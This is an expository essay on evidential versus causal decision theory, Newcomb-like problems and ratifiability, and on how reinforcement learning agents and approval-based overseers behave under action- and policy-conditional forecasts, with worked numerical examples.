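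In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, 40 such rows are enough to assess all 4¹⁰ (more than a million) deterministic policies. A model of what happens under a single policy would need only 10 rows, but the agent would have to learn new rows for each policy it wanted to assess.

Forecasts conditional on the action are harder to learn than forecasts under one policy. If an agent uses four actions equally often in a given state, the estimate for each action draws on a quarter of the data for that state, so its typical error is about twice as large as it would be with all the data. The added difficulty is worthwhile for an agent that is deciding what to do, but not for a technician who only wants to know when a robot will next need charging.

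A third option is to make the policy an input, as Bai and colleagues do with their critic. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains a predictor that takes a state, an action and a policy label, and predicts which states the agent will visit if it takes the action and then follows the policy. One model can then serve a family of policies without retraining. *BeJEPA* (2026) uses two predictors for a humanoid robot, one for the immediate result of an action and one for what the policy will achieve afterwards.

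### A direct comparison

*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) directly compares action-conditional and policy-conditional prediction. The agent makes predictions as a training exercise, not to plan. It learns to compress each state into a few numbers from which it can predict the compressed next state. In the policy-conditional version, a single predictor learns what happens on average under the policy that collected the data. In the action-conditional version, each action has its own predictor.

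In theory, the two versions keep different features of the state. Under each action, a feature has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly its present value predicts its next value. Policy-conditional training favours features for which the square of the average eigenvalue is large, while action-conditional training uses the average of the squares instead. If a feature's eigenvalue is 0.8 under one action and −0.8 under another, the average is 0, so policy-conditional training tends to discard the feature. The average of the squares is 0.64, so action-conditional training may keep it. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance across actions, so action-conditional training gives extra weight to features that distinguish between actions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the data contain all states and actions equally often and that moving from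 one state to another is as likely as moving back.

Khetarpal and colleagues first tested this on randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, compressing each state to 4 numbers. They measured how well the compressed states could reproduce three quantities: the value of a state under the policy, the Q-value of each action, and each action's advantage (its Q-value minus the value of the state). The table gives the mean squared errors over 100 runs, so lower is better.

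| Quantity | Policy-conditional training | Action-conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 6.32 | 6.48 |
| Q-value | 8.31 | 8.01 |
| Advantage | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The differences in the first two rows are small, and the one for Q-values is within the margin of error. The difference is clear for the advantage, which matters most for choosing an action because it measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues altered the policy slightly and measured how much the learned representation changed. They also included a third training method, based on the difference between the other two. The action-conditional representation changed least of the three in 76% to 91% of runs, depending on the size of the alteration.

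They then added the training exercises to agents that were learning complete tasks. In four small grid worlds, with tasks such as fetching a key or remembering an object, action-conditional training did better in three and about equally well in one. In three classic control problems, it did better at balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, and about equally well at swinging up a jointed arm. In the 2024 version, they concluded that action-conditional training was better overall.

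In the published version of the paper, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a weaker conclusion, reporting that the two methods either performed very similarly across many tasks or differed in ways that depended on the task. They attributed this to the fact that the theory relates the methods to modified versions of the value, Q-value and advantage rather than the true ones. This weakens the case for conditioning on the action to learn representations, but not the case for doing so in planning, since a planner still needs a separate forecast for each action.

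Later experiments support the weaker conclusion. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate recorded behaviour, mostly short journeys through mazes, and also to predict states at varying distances into the future. They then tested the agents on more distant goals. The average success rate was 33% whether or not the predictor received the action, although results varied between tasks. Predicting only the next state reduced the average to 24%, so the prediction distance mattered more than whether the predictor received the action. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that training agents to make similar predictions under their current policy was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

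Bagatella and colleagues asked which policy such predictions should assume. They compared TD-JEPA, which predicts the results of the policies it is training, with two methods that predict the results of whatever policy produced the data. On simulated movement tasks with camera images, TD-JEPA scored 629 out of 1,000. The method that predicts many steps ahead scored 582, and the one that predicts a single step scored 514. On navigation and object-handling tasks with camera images, where the data came from more expert behaviour, all three succeeded about 41% of the time.

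## The action as evidence and the action as intervention

An action-conditional forecast can suppose an action as evidence or as an intervention, and the two can favour different choices. On the evidential reading, the driver treats taking the bridge as evidence about her habit, and her chance of arriving on time by bridge is 0.68. On the causal reading, she imagines that a coin toss sends her over the bridge this morning, so she learns nothing about her habit, and her chance is 0.60. Her chance through the tunnel is 0.62 either way, so she should take the bridge on the evidential reading and the tunnel on the causal reading.

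### Weighting the hidden states

The two readings differ only in the weight they give to each hidden state. Leaving out the history, which is the same for both, Everitt and colleagues write the evidential forecast as

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

and the causal forecast as

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s, a).

In the driver's case, the hidden state s is her habit. Both formulas use the same chances by bridge, 0.7 with habit B and 0.5 with habit T. The evidential formula weights them by 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of the habits given that she takes the bridge. The causal formula weights them by 0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities she had before supposing anything, and gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60.

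Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, calculated using P(e | a). Causal decision theory uses P(e | do(a)) instead. The theories agree whenever the action is independent of the hidden state, because P(s | a) then equals P(s). They also assign the same expected utility to an action such as taking the tunnel, whose results are the same in every hidden state.

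Causal decision theorists argue that an agent's choice of action should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it is evidence about the hidden state, even if the action doesn't affect that state.

### The do-operator

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the driver's graph, arrows run from her habit to her route and her arrival, and from her route to her arrival. She can calculate the causal forecast for the bridge in four steps:

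1. Write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes: P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).
2. Delete the action's factor, P(a | s). It describes how her habit normally leads her to choose a route, and an intervention from outside overrides that. This leaves P(s) × P(e | s, a).
3. Set the action to "bridge" wherever it appears in the remaining factors. For arriving on time, the product is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with habit B and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with habit T.
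4. Add up the hidden states: 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Ordinary conditioning keeps the factor P(a | s), which is why it gives 0.68 instead.

The soda-can robot faced a similar gap. The log showed an average of 7.4 cans per search, but the robot would find an average of 5 if it searched every day. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both tell the robot to expect 5, because its own decision to search, unlike the operator's, is not evidence of a meeting. The theorists disagree only when the agent's own choice is correlated with a hidden state.

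The causal forecast depends on which hidden causes the model includes, as well as on the probabilities of actions and outcomes. Suppose the driver's model leaves out habits and includes only her on-time rates, 68% for bridge trips and 62% for tunnel trips, with the rest left to chance. The graph then has no arrow into her route for an intervention to remove, so the causal forecast for the bridge rises to 0.68, while the evidential forecast stays the same. Everitt and colleagues show that the two theories always agree if a modeller merges all the hidden states into one. They consider it an open question how a modeller should decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state.

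### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, calculates the evidential values as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

On the causal reading, the agent has a single probability q that the opaque box is full, and uses it for both options:

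- One box: q × $1,000,000.
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

In the causal calculation, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability q the agent gives to the opaque box being full. If q is 0.5, for example, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation. Kment notes that even some philosophers who otherwise favour two-boxing feel tempted to take one box if the predictor is certain to be right.

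The evidential advice does depend on accuracy, but only slightly. If the predictor is right with probability α, one box is worth 1,000,000α dollars. Two boxes are worth

1,000α + 1,001,000(1 − α) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000α.

Taking one box is worth more if 2,000,000α is greater than 1,001,000, that is, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. In general, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. In the version with $1 and $10, this gives 0.5 + 1/20 = 0.55, the accuracy at which the best policy switched from always two-boxing to always one-boxing.

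### The parasite and the kitten

Everitt and colleagues also describe a problem in which the evidential advice looks wrong. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also ill. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it adds 1 unit of utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. The agent thinks it is 50% likely to be infected. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time.

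| | Infected | Healthy | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −9 | 1 | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Leave it alone | −10 | 0 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

On the evidential reading, petting the kitten raises the probability of infection to 80% and leaving it alone lowers the probability to 20%, so the agent should leave it alone. The probability stays at 50% either way on the causal reading, so the agent should pet the kitten. Philosophers traditionally call this the smoking lesion problem, after a version in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Everitt and colleagues prefer the parasite version because smoking is now well known to cause cancer.

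Many people find it absurd to leave the kitten alone. The agent either has the parasite or doesn't, and giving up a small pleasure won't make it healthier. Even a weak correlation produces this advice. The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone whenever infection is more than 10 percentage points more likely given petting than given not petting. It would do so even if infected agents petted kittens 56% of the time and healthy ones 44%.

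Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it gives this advice, since an agent that has noticed its urge to pet the kitten may learn nothing more from petting it.

The case closely resembles Newcomb's problem in its formal structure. Petting the kitten, like taking both boxes, is better in every hidden state but is a sign of being in a bad one. Everitt and colleagues would take one box and pet the kitten. By their standard, evidential decision theory is wrong about the kitten and causal decision theory is wrong about the boxes, so they conclude that neither is the final answer.

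### The dominance argument

The main argument for two-boxing has three premises:

1. The agent's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. If one option has a better outcome than another in every possible state, and the choice has no effect on which state is the real one, the agent should prefer that option.

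It follows that the agent should take both boxes. Both sides accept the first two premises, which are part of the story, and disagree about the third.

An evidential decision theorist can accept a different dominance principle, which applies only when the probability of each state is the same whichever option the agent chooses. The example of the student deciding whether to study showed why dominance reasoning needs a condition like this. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the evidential condition, since the box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. Kment shows that each theory supports a dominance principle with its own condition. This makes the argument less persuasive to evidential decision theorists, because its third premise already assumes that the relevant kind of independence is causal.

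Nozick suggested an argument similar to the one about the friend who has seen inside the opaque box, but replaced the friend with a better-informed version of the agent. The agent knows that this version of itself would take both boxes, so it should do the same.

An evidential decision theorist can agree that an agent who has seen inside the box should take both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Everitt and colleagues' evidential agents do take both in this case. The weak point in the argument is the inference that an uninformed agent should do the same. An agent about to take one box should expect that its better-informed self would see a million dollars, while an agent about to take both should expect that it would see an empty box. Deferring to the better-informed self means ignoring this difference. Causal decision theorists think the agent should ignore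 it, because its choice can't put money in the box.

### The argument from wealth

One-boxers have an argument of their own, which philosophers often call "Why ain'cha rich?":

1. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and agents who take both leave with $11,000.
2. The agent knows this before it chooses, and it cares only about money.
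3. If an agent knows that those who choose one way do better on average, by its own standard, than those who choose another way, it should choose as they do.

Two-boxers reject the third premise because the averages compare people who had different opportunities, the same point they make about passengers in business class. One-boxers respond that an agent doesn't know whether the box is full or empty when it chooses, and that its choice is excellent evidence about which it is.

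The kitten problem is a better objection to the third premise. Agents who leave the kitten alone average a utility of −2, compared with −7 for those who pet it, so by the same reasoning the agent should leave it alone. Everitt and colleagues say that what counts is "*whether you win*", meaning how much utility the agent gets. They count one-boxing as winning in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer, but they don't apply that comparison to the kitten problem, where agents who leave the kitten alone end up healthier.

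Comparing ways of deciding instead of single choices makes the two verdicts easier to reconcile. The predictor responds to how the agent decides, so agents whose rule is to take one box will usually find it full. The parasite infects its hosts regardless of how they decide, so a rule of petting kittens doesn't make anyone ill. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both theories, relies on this difference.

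Judging theories by wealth can also count against evidential decision theory. Suppose the opaque box becomes transparent, and the predictor puts the million in it only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential agent takes both boxes, just as a causal agent does. The predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find the million box empty. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* describes the philosopher Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable. When he applies it to an agent's dispositions, it favours taking one box even when both are transparent, although the agent would knowingly give up $1,000.

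These arguments haven't produced agreement. In PhilPeople's latest survey, from 2020, two-boxing led by only about eight percentage points. The 48 decision theorists who answered were more united, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised cases with no predictor in which causal decision theory still seems to go wrong. In one, which Kment slightly simplifies, the agent is certain that the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The agent must choose whether to raise its arm. The payoffs depend on the proposition P that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that the agent will not raise its arm.

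| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't affect yesterday or the laws, so on the causal reading it uses the same probability p for P under both options. Raising the arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising the arm is therefore worth $9 more, whatever p is. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1, whereas if it keeps its arm down, P is true and it wins $1. The $10 and −$10 in the table can never occur, and the agent can work this out in advance. The evidential reading therefore values raising the arm at −$1 and keeping it down at $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down.

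Raising the arm also dominates keeping it down, and the choice has no effect on whether P is true. If Ahmed is right about this case, the third premise of the dominance argument is false as stated.

In another of Ahmed's cases, an agent is highly confident of a deterministic law L and must either assert or deny it. The agent gets 1 unit of utility for saying something true and 0 for saying something false, so asserting L seems the obvious choice. Causal decision theorists often evaluate an action by asking what would happen if the agent took it. On a standard account, this means keeping the past almost the same and allowing a tiny violation of the laws just before the action. Suppose L is true and the agent asserts it. L and the past allow only one course of events, so if the agent had denied L after the same past, L would have been false and the denial true. Denying L would therefore earn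 a point whenever asserting it would, so causal decision theory never ranks the assertion higher.

One repair is to keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly instead. This gives the right answer in both cases. But Kment constructs another bet, on a proposition that depends only on the laws, and the repaired theory again recommends raising the arm.

Another reply, from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, is that an agent whose action is already determined doesn't really face a choice, so it should evaluate its options on the assumption that the action isn't determined. In a version of the arm case where the agent is only highly confident of a deterministic law, he accepts that it should raise its arm. Kment objects with a case where an agent who is nearly certain that determinism is true can bet on it or against it. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if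 it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent should disregard an outcome if it is certain that reaching it by that action would violate the laws of nature. This removes the $10 and the −$10 from the table, and the remaining payoffs give the right answer. Kment replies by adding a coin that someone tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If the agent raises its arm, P is false, so it wins only with heads, a 40% chance. If it keeps its arm down, P is true, so it wins with tails, a 60% chance. But the agent could win or lose by either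 action without breaking any law, so it has no outcome to disregard. The amended theory therefore values raising the arm at 0.4 + 0.6p and keeping it down at 0.6p, which favors raising the arm, the worse bet.

In Kment's theory, which combines the two readings, the agent should judge each option on the assumption that the facts it can't affect leave that option possible. If the agent is certain that those facts determine its action, assuming that an option is possible amounts to assuming that the agent will take it, so each option has its evidential value. If the agent is certain that they don't, both options are possible anyway, so each has its causal value. Otherwise, each option's value is a weighted average of its evidential and causal values.

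In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain its choice is determined should therefore take one box, and an agent that is certain it isn't should take both. Critics object that this advice changes too suddenly. Suppose the agent becomes convinced that the past gives one of the choices a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead at each step, but falls $979,000 behind once the agent is certain that the past determines its choice. Kment replies that the jump is to be expected, because only an agent with that certainty can infer anything about the box from the assumption that an option is possible.

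In practice, the theory would rarely favour two-boxing, because only an agent that is almost certain its choice is not determined would take both boxes. If an agent sees even a 1% chance that its choice is determined, and considers both choices and both possible contents of the box equally likely, then one box is worth about $502,500 and two boxes about $498,500.

### An agent with an overseer

A machine can contain both readings at once. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that chooses its action to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer can be a person or a program, and it replaces the reward function of reinforcement learning. After the agent acts, the overseer estimates how much utility the designers will get and gives that estimate as the score. The overseer must treat the action as either evidence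 or an intervention to estimate the utility, and the agent must do the same to forecast its score.

Whose reading determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer looks at. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent gets. The overseer needs only that amount, so the score equals the money and the overseer's reading makes no difference. An agent that uses the evidential reading forecasts a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, so it takes one. An agent that uses the causal reading takes both because it expects a score 1,000 higher than for one box.

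Suppose the overseer never sees the money, which goes into a hidden investment, and has to work out the score from the agent's choice. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A causal overseer that thinks the box is 50% likely to be full gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. Whether the agent itself reasons evidentially or causally no longer matters, because its action affects the score directly and no hidden state links the two in any other way. Any agent that knows how the overseer scores will choose whichever option the overseer scores higher.

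| Agent's reading | Overseer's reading | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Two boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Two boxes | One box |
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |

Oesterheld proves this for all such problems, not just Newcomb's. When the overseer's observations make the action irrelevant to its estimate, the choice depends on whether the agent treats the action as evidence or as an intervention. If the overseer judges by the action alone, the choice depends instead on how the overseer treats it.

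An overseer who believes in causal decision theory and sees only the agent's action has to choose between giving scores she considers accurate and training the behaviour she considers rational. If the agent takes both boxes, she thinks it chose correctly but probably got only $1,000. She therefore accepts that the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of how much money the agent made. But if she uses that formula for the score, she will train the agent to take one box.

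Designers who want the overseer's reading to prevail should therefore have the overseer give its score before it sees any results. Oesterheld warns that these scores will be less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer judges by both the action and the results, the designers need to give the agent and the overseer the same reading. The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a world model. It leaves out links that are not causal, such as the link between two copies of a program that must make the same choice.

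## Forecasts that hold the existing policy fixed

If an agent supposes its existing policy as well as an action, the evidential and causal readings often give the same forecast. If the driver supposes that she has habit T, her chance of arriving on time by bridge is 0.5, whether she treats the trip as evidence of her habit or as the result of a coin toss. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reasons this way takes both boxes. Many reinforcement learning algorithms score actions this way, which can lead them to replace a policy with one that earns less.

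### How the policy screens off the action

Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9, choosing at random, and the predictor knows this policy but can't foresee the random draw. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.9. The outcome of the draw then says nothing more about the box:

P(full | one box, π) = P(full | two boxes, π) = 0.9.

With the original prizes, one box is worth $900,000 and two boxes are worth $901,000.

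Under the evidential reading, the actions rank differently if the agent doesn't know its policy. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a 90% one-boxer or a 10% one-boxer. Like the driver, it can learn about its policy from its action. If it takes one box, it is 90% likely to be a 90% one-boxer, so the probability that the box is full is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it takes both, the probability is 0.18. Taking one box is therefore worth $820,000 in expectation, and taking both is worth $181,000. If the agent learned its policy, taking both would rank higher, whichever policy it had.

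The policy screens off the action from the prediction only if the predictor has no other information about what the agent will do. A program usually makes its "random" choices with a formula and a starting number. A predictor that knows the starting number can forecast the choice itself, and one-boxing is then evidence of a full box even for an agent that knows its own policy.

### Newcomblike decision processes

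Bell and colleagues define a general class of problems, called Newcomblike decision processes, in which the world responds to the policy. A Newcomblike decision process has states, actions and a discount factor, like a Markov decision process, but the probabilities of the next state and reward depend on the policy as well as on the current state and action. The world may respond to the policy in any way, so the definition is broader than the usual models in game theory, which assume that the other players respond rationally. For example, it covers people who cut off a cautious self-driving car, even if they are not responding rationally.

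In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, which is also the agent's probability of one-boxing. One box therefore pays 10p on average, and two boxes pay 10p + 5. The average payoff of the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | One box | Two boxes | Policy as a whole |
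|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, yet the agent's average payoff is higher the more often it one-boxes. An agent with p = 0.9 might see that two-boxing earns 14 and one-boxing earns 9, and decide to always take both boxes. Once the predictor reads the new policy, the agent's average payoff falls from 9.5 to 5. The figure of 14 was correct for an agent that usually one-boxes and takes both boxes once, but no agent can earn 14 by taking both boxes every time.

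Causal decision theorists still think 14 and 9 are the right numbers to compare if the agent faces the boxes only once and the predictor has already filled them.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists have argued that their theory also favours two-boxing, because a rational agent knows enough about itself to screen off its action. This argument is called the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats by causing a noticeable tickle whenever they see a kitten. An agent that feels the tickle concludes that it is, say, 80% likely to be infected. Petting the kitten gives it no further evidence, so the probability is 80% whether or not it does. Petting is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and leaving the kitten alone is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8, so the evidential agent pets it.

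Most decisions don't come with a tickle. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argued that an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can do the same job. His argument has four steps:

1. The predictor can forecast the agent's choice only because something influences both the choice and the forecast.
2. In a rational agent, this common cause influences the choice only by way of the agent's beliefs and desires.
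3. The agent knows what it believes and desires.
4. Its choice is therefore no further evidence about the forecast, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one on the evidential reading too.

The agent's beliefs and desires, together with its rule for acting on them, have the same role as the policy in Bell and colleagues' problem.

Critics have questioned the second and third steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires or don't act on them, and that a decision theory should advise these agents too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know what it wants and still doubt that it chooses by maximising expected utility. Its choice would then give it new evidence about how it decides, and so about the forecast.

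Lewis also thought that if the defence works, it shows that a fully rational agent never faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose self-knowledge screens off the choice, so that the probability of a full box is some number x whichever option the agent takes. The agent then expects the predictor to be right with probability x if it one-boxes and 1 − x if it two-boxes. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.9. Neal's definition of the problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either choice. An agent that could screen off its choice would fail this condition. Neal still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but on causal grounds.

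### Thinking until the correlation disappears

The tickle defence also assumes that an agent can reach the necessary self-knowledge by deliberating. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled an agent that keeps revising its probability of two-boxing as it deliberates, growing more confident that it will choose whichever option has the higher evidential value. As the agent approaches certainty, the correlation between its choice and the box's contents shrinks to zero, as Eells and Richard Jeffrey supposed.

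An evidential agent in this model can settle just short of certainty that it will take one box. One-boxing has the higher value as long as the probability of a full box is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, since $1,000 is 0.1% of $1,000,000. Suppose this gap is 4x(1 − x), where x is the agent's current probability of two-boxing. An agent that starts undecided, at x = 0.5, sees a gap of 100 percentage points and moves towards one-boxing. At about x = 0.00025, the gap has shrunk to 0.1 points and the options tie. If x falls further, two-boxing becomes better and the agent moves back. The agent therefore stays near x = 0.00025 and never reaches the verdict of causal decision theory, which is to take both boxes.

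Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the agent has no reason to stop there, because the choice and the box are still correlated and further reflection might reveal something relevant. In his model, the agent keeps examining its own attitudes even when the options tie, and the two probabilities of a full box keep getting closer. Two-boxing eventually looks better, and the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

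Huttegger accepts that the repair is incomplete if the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by reflection. Some of the correlation then remains, and an evidential agent may take one box. Huttegger thinks such an agent has a problem anyway, because it believes that something other than its beliefs, its desires and its own standard of choice is influencing what it does. But an AI system whose predictor has studied its code might be in this position, and its belief could be true.

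### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey took a different approach in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He proposed that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions, meaning decisions that would still look best on the supposition that the agent had finally made them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. For any two acts A and B, let

U(B | A) = Σₛ P(s | A) × u(B, s),

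where s is a state that the acts don't affect and u(B, s) is the utility of doing B in that state. This is the value of B to an agent that has learned it will do A. The act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

The definition of ratifiability uses both readings. The agent treats its decision as evidence about the state, then compares its options with the state's probabilities held fixed. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. An agent that supposes it will one-box expects $990,000, but with the same probabilities it would expect $991,000 from taking both boxes, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that supposes it will two-box expects $11,000 and would expect only $10,000 from taking one box, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice.

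Ratifiability also helps with a case that the philosopher Andy Egan devised against causal decision theory. An assassin is deciding whether to pull a trigger, and she knows that people who do so are likely to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion, she will expect a good shot and fire. But if she fires, she probably has the lesion and will miss, so firing is not ratifiable.

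Some problems have no ratifiable choice. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, a man must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will be waiting there. Whichever city the man supposes he will choose, the other looks safer. He could avoid this problem by tossing a coin, if Death can't predict how it lands. Skyrms warns that this may not work, because randomising could carry a penalty or the predictor could foresee the result.

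Other problems have more than one ratifiable option. Skyrms describes a nice demon that rewards the agent if it has correctly predicted the agent's choice, with 1 unit for the first option and 2 for the second. Both options are ratifiable. An evidential agent values them at 1 and 2 however long it deliberates, so it takes the second. But a causal agent that has somehow become sure it will take the first expects 1 unit from the first and 0 from the second, so it has no reason to change its mind. The case is part of Skyrms's proof that, under mild assumptions about deliberation, no general account can make evidential and causal decision theory agree at the moment of choice.

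J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett suggest ranking options by how ratifiable they are. The score for A against B is U(A | A) − U(B | A), which is 1 for the first option in the nice demon case and 2 for the second. Jack Spencer objects that this ranking can forbid an option the agent will take, even when that option has the best prospects given that the agent takes it.

Jeffrey had hoped that ratifiability would let evidential decision theory recommend two-boxing without referring to causes, but he conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't always match causal decision theory. Skyrms points out that Jeffrey's test needs a list of states that the acts don't influence, and that an agent with such a list could simply calculate causal expected utility. One-boxers have the more basic complaint that ratifiability can rule out a policy that earns more. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's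 problem, the only ratifiable policy earns 5, while always one-boxing earns 10.

### What a learner can settle on

A value-based learner estimates each action's Q-value, updates the estimates from the rewards it receives, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning and SARSA are two common ways of making the updates. Bell and colleagues studied how such learners behave when the world responds to their policies. They treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is then ratifiable if every action it might produce has the highest Q-value, given that policy.

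Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

- The learner's probability of taking an action with the highest estimate, or one arbitrarily close to it, approaches 1.
- If the policy converges, the estimates approach the true Q-values under the policy it converges to.

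Learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action meet the second condition in continuous problems, where a small change in policy makes only a small change in what happens. To do so, they must keep trying every action and reduce their learning rates at a suitable pace.

The proof shows that if a learner converges to a policy, its probability of taking any action that is worse than the best one under that policy falls to zero. For example, suppose a learner settled on one-boxing with probability 0.9. Its estimates would approach 9 for taking one box and 14 for taking both. Once the estimate for two-boxing was clearly higher, the learner would take both boxes almost every time, so it could not have settled on 0.9. The same reasoning rules out every policy except always two-boxing, so a learner of this kind can't converge to the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

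A learner that stops exploring can converge to a wider range of policies. Bell and colleagues prove that it must still converge to a policy whose actions all have the same Q-value, but the actions it has given up may be better. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. A learner that happens to give up two-boxing early can therefore keep one-boxing forever, because it never finds out that it could get 15 by two-boxing.

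Every continuous problem has at least one ratifiable policy. The proof pairs each policy with the set of policies that take only actions that are best given the original policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which is what being ratifiable means. A discontinuous problem may have no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to be in, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. Then no policy is ratifiable, not even an equal mix, because under that mix Aleppo is certain to be safe. Bell and colleagues believe that many realistic problems are continuous, for example because an observer may have to estimate a policy's probabilities by sampling its behaviour.

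A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. Suppose two players draw their actions independently from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but they earn each player 2, 1 and 2/3 on average. In symmetric games like this one, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

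The prisoner's dilemma is another such game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When both cooperate with probability p, a player expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting looks better whatever p is. Yet each player gets 3 if both always cooperate, compared with 1 if both always defect.

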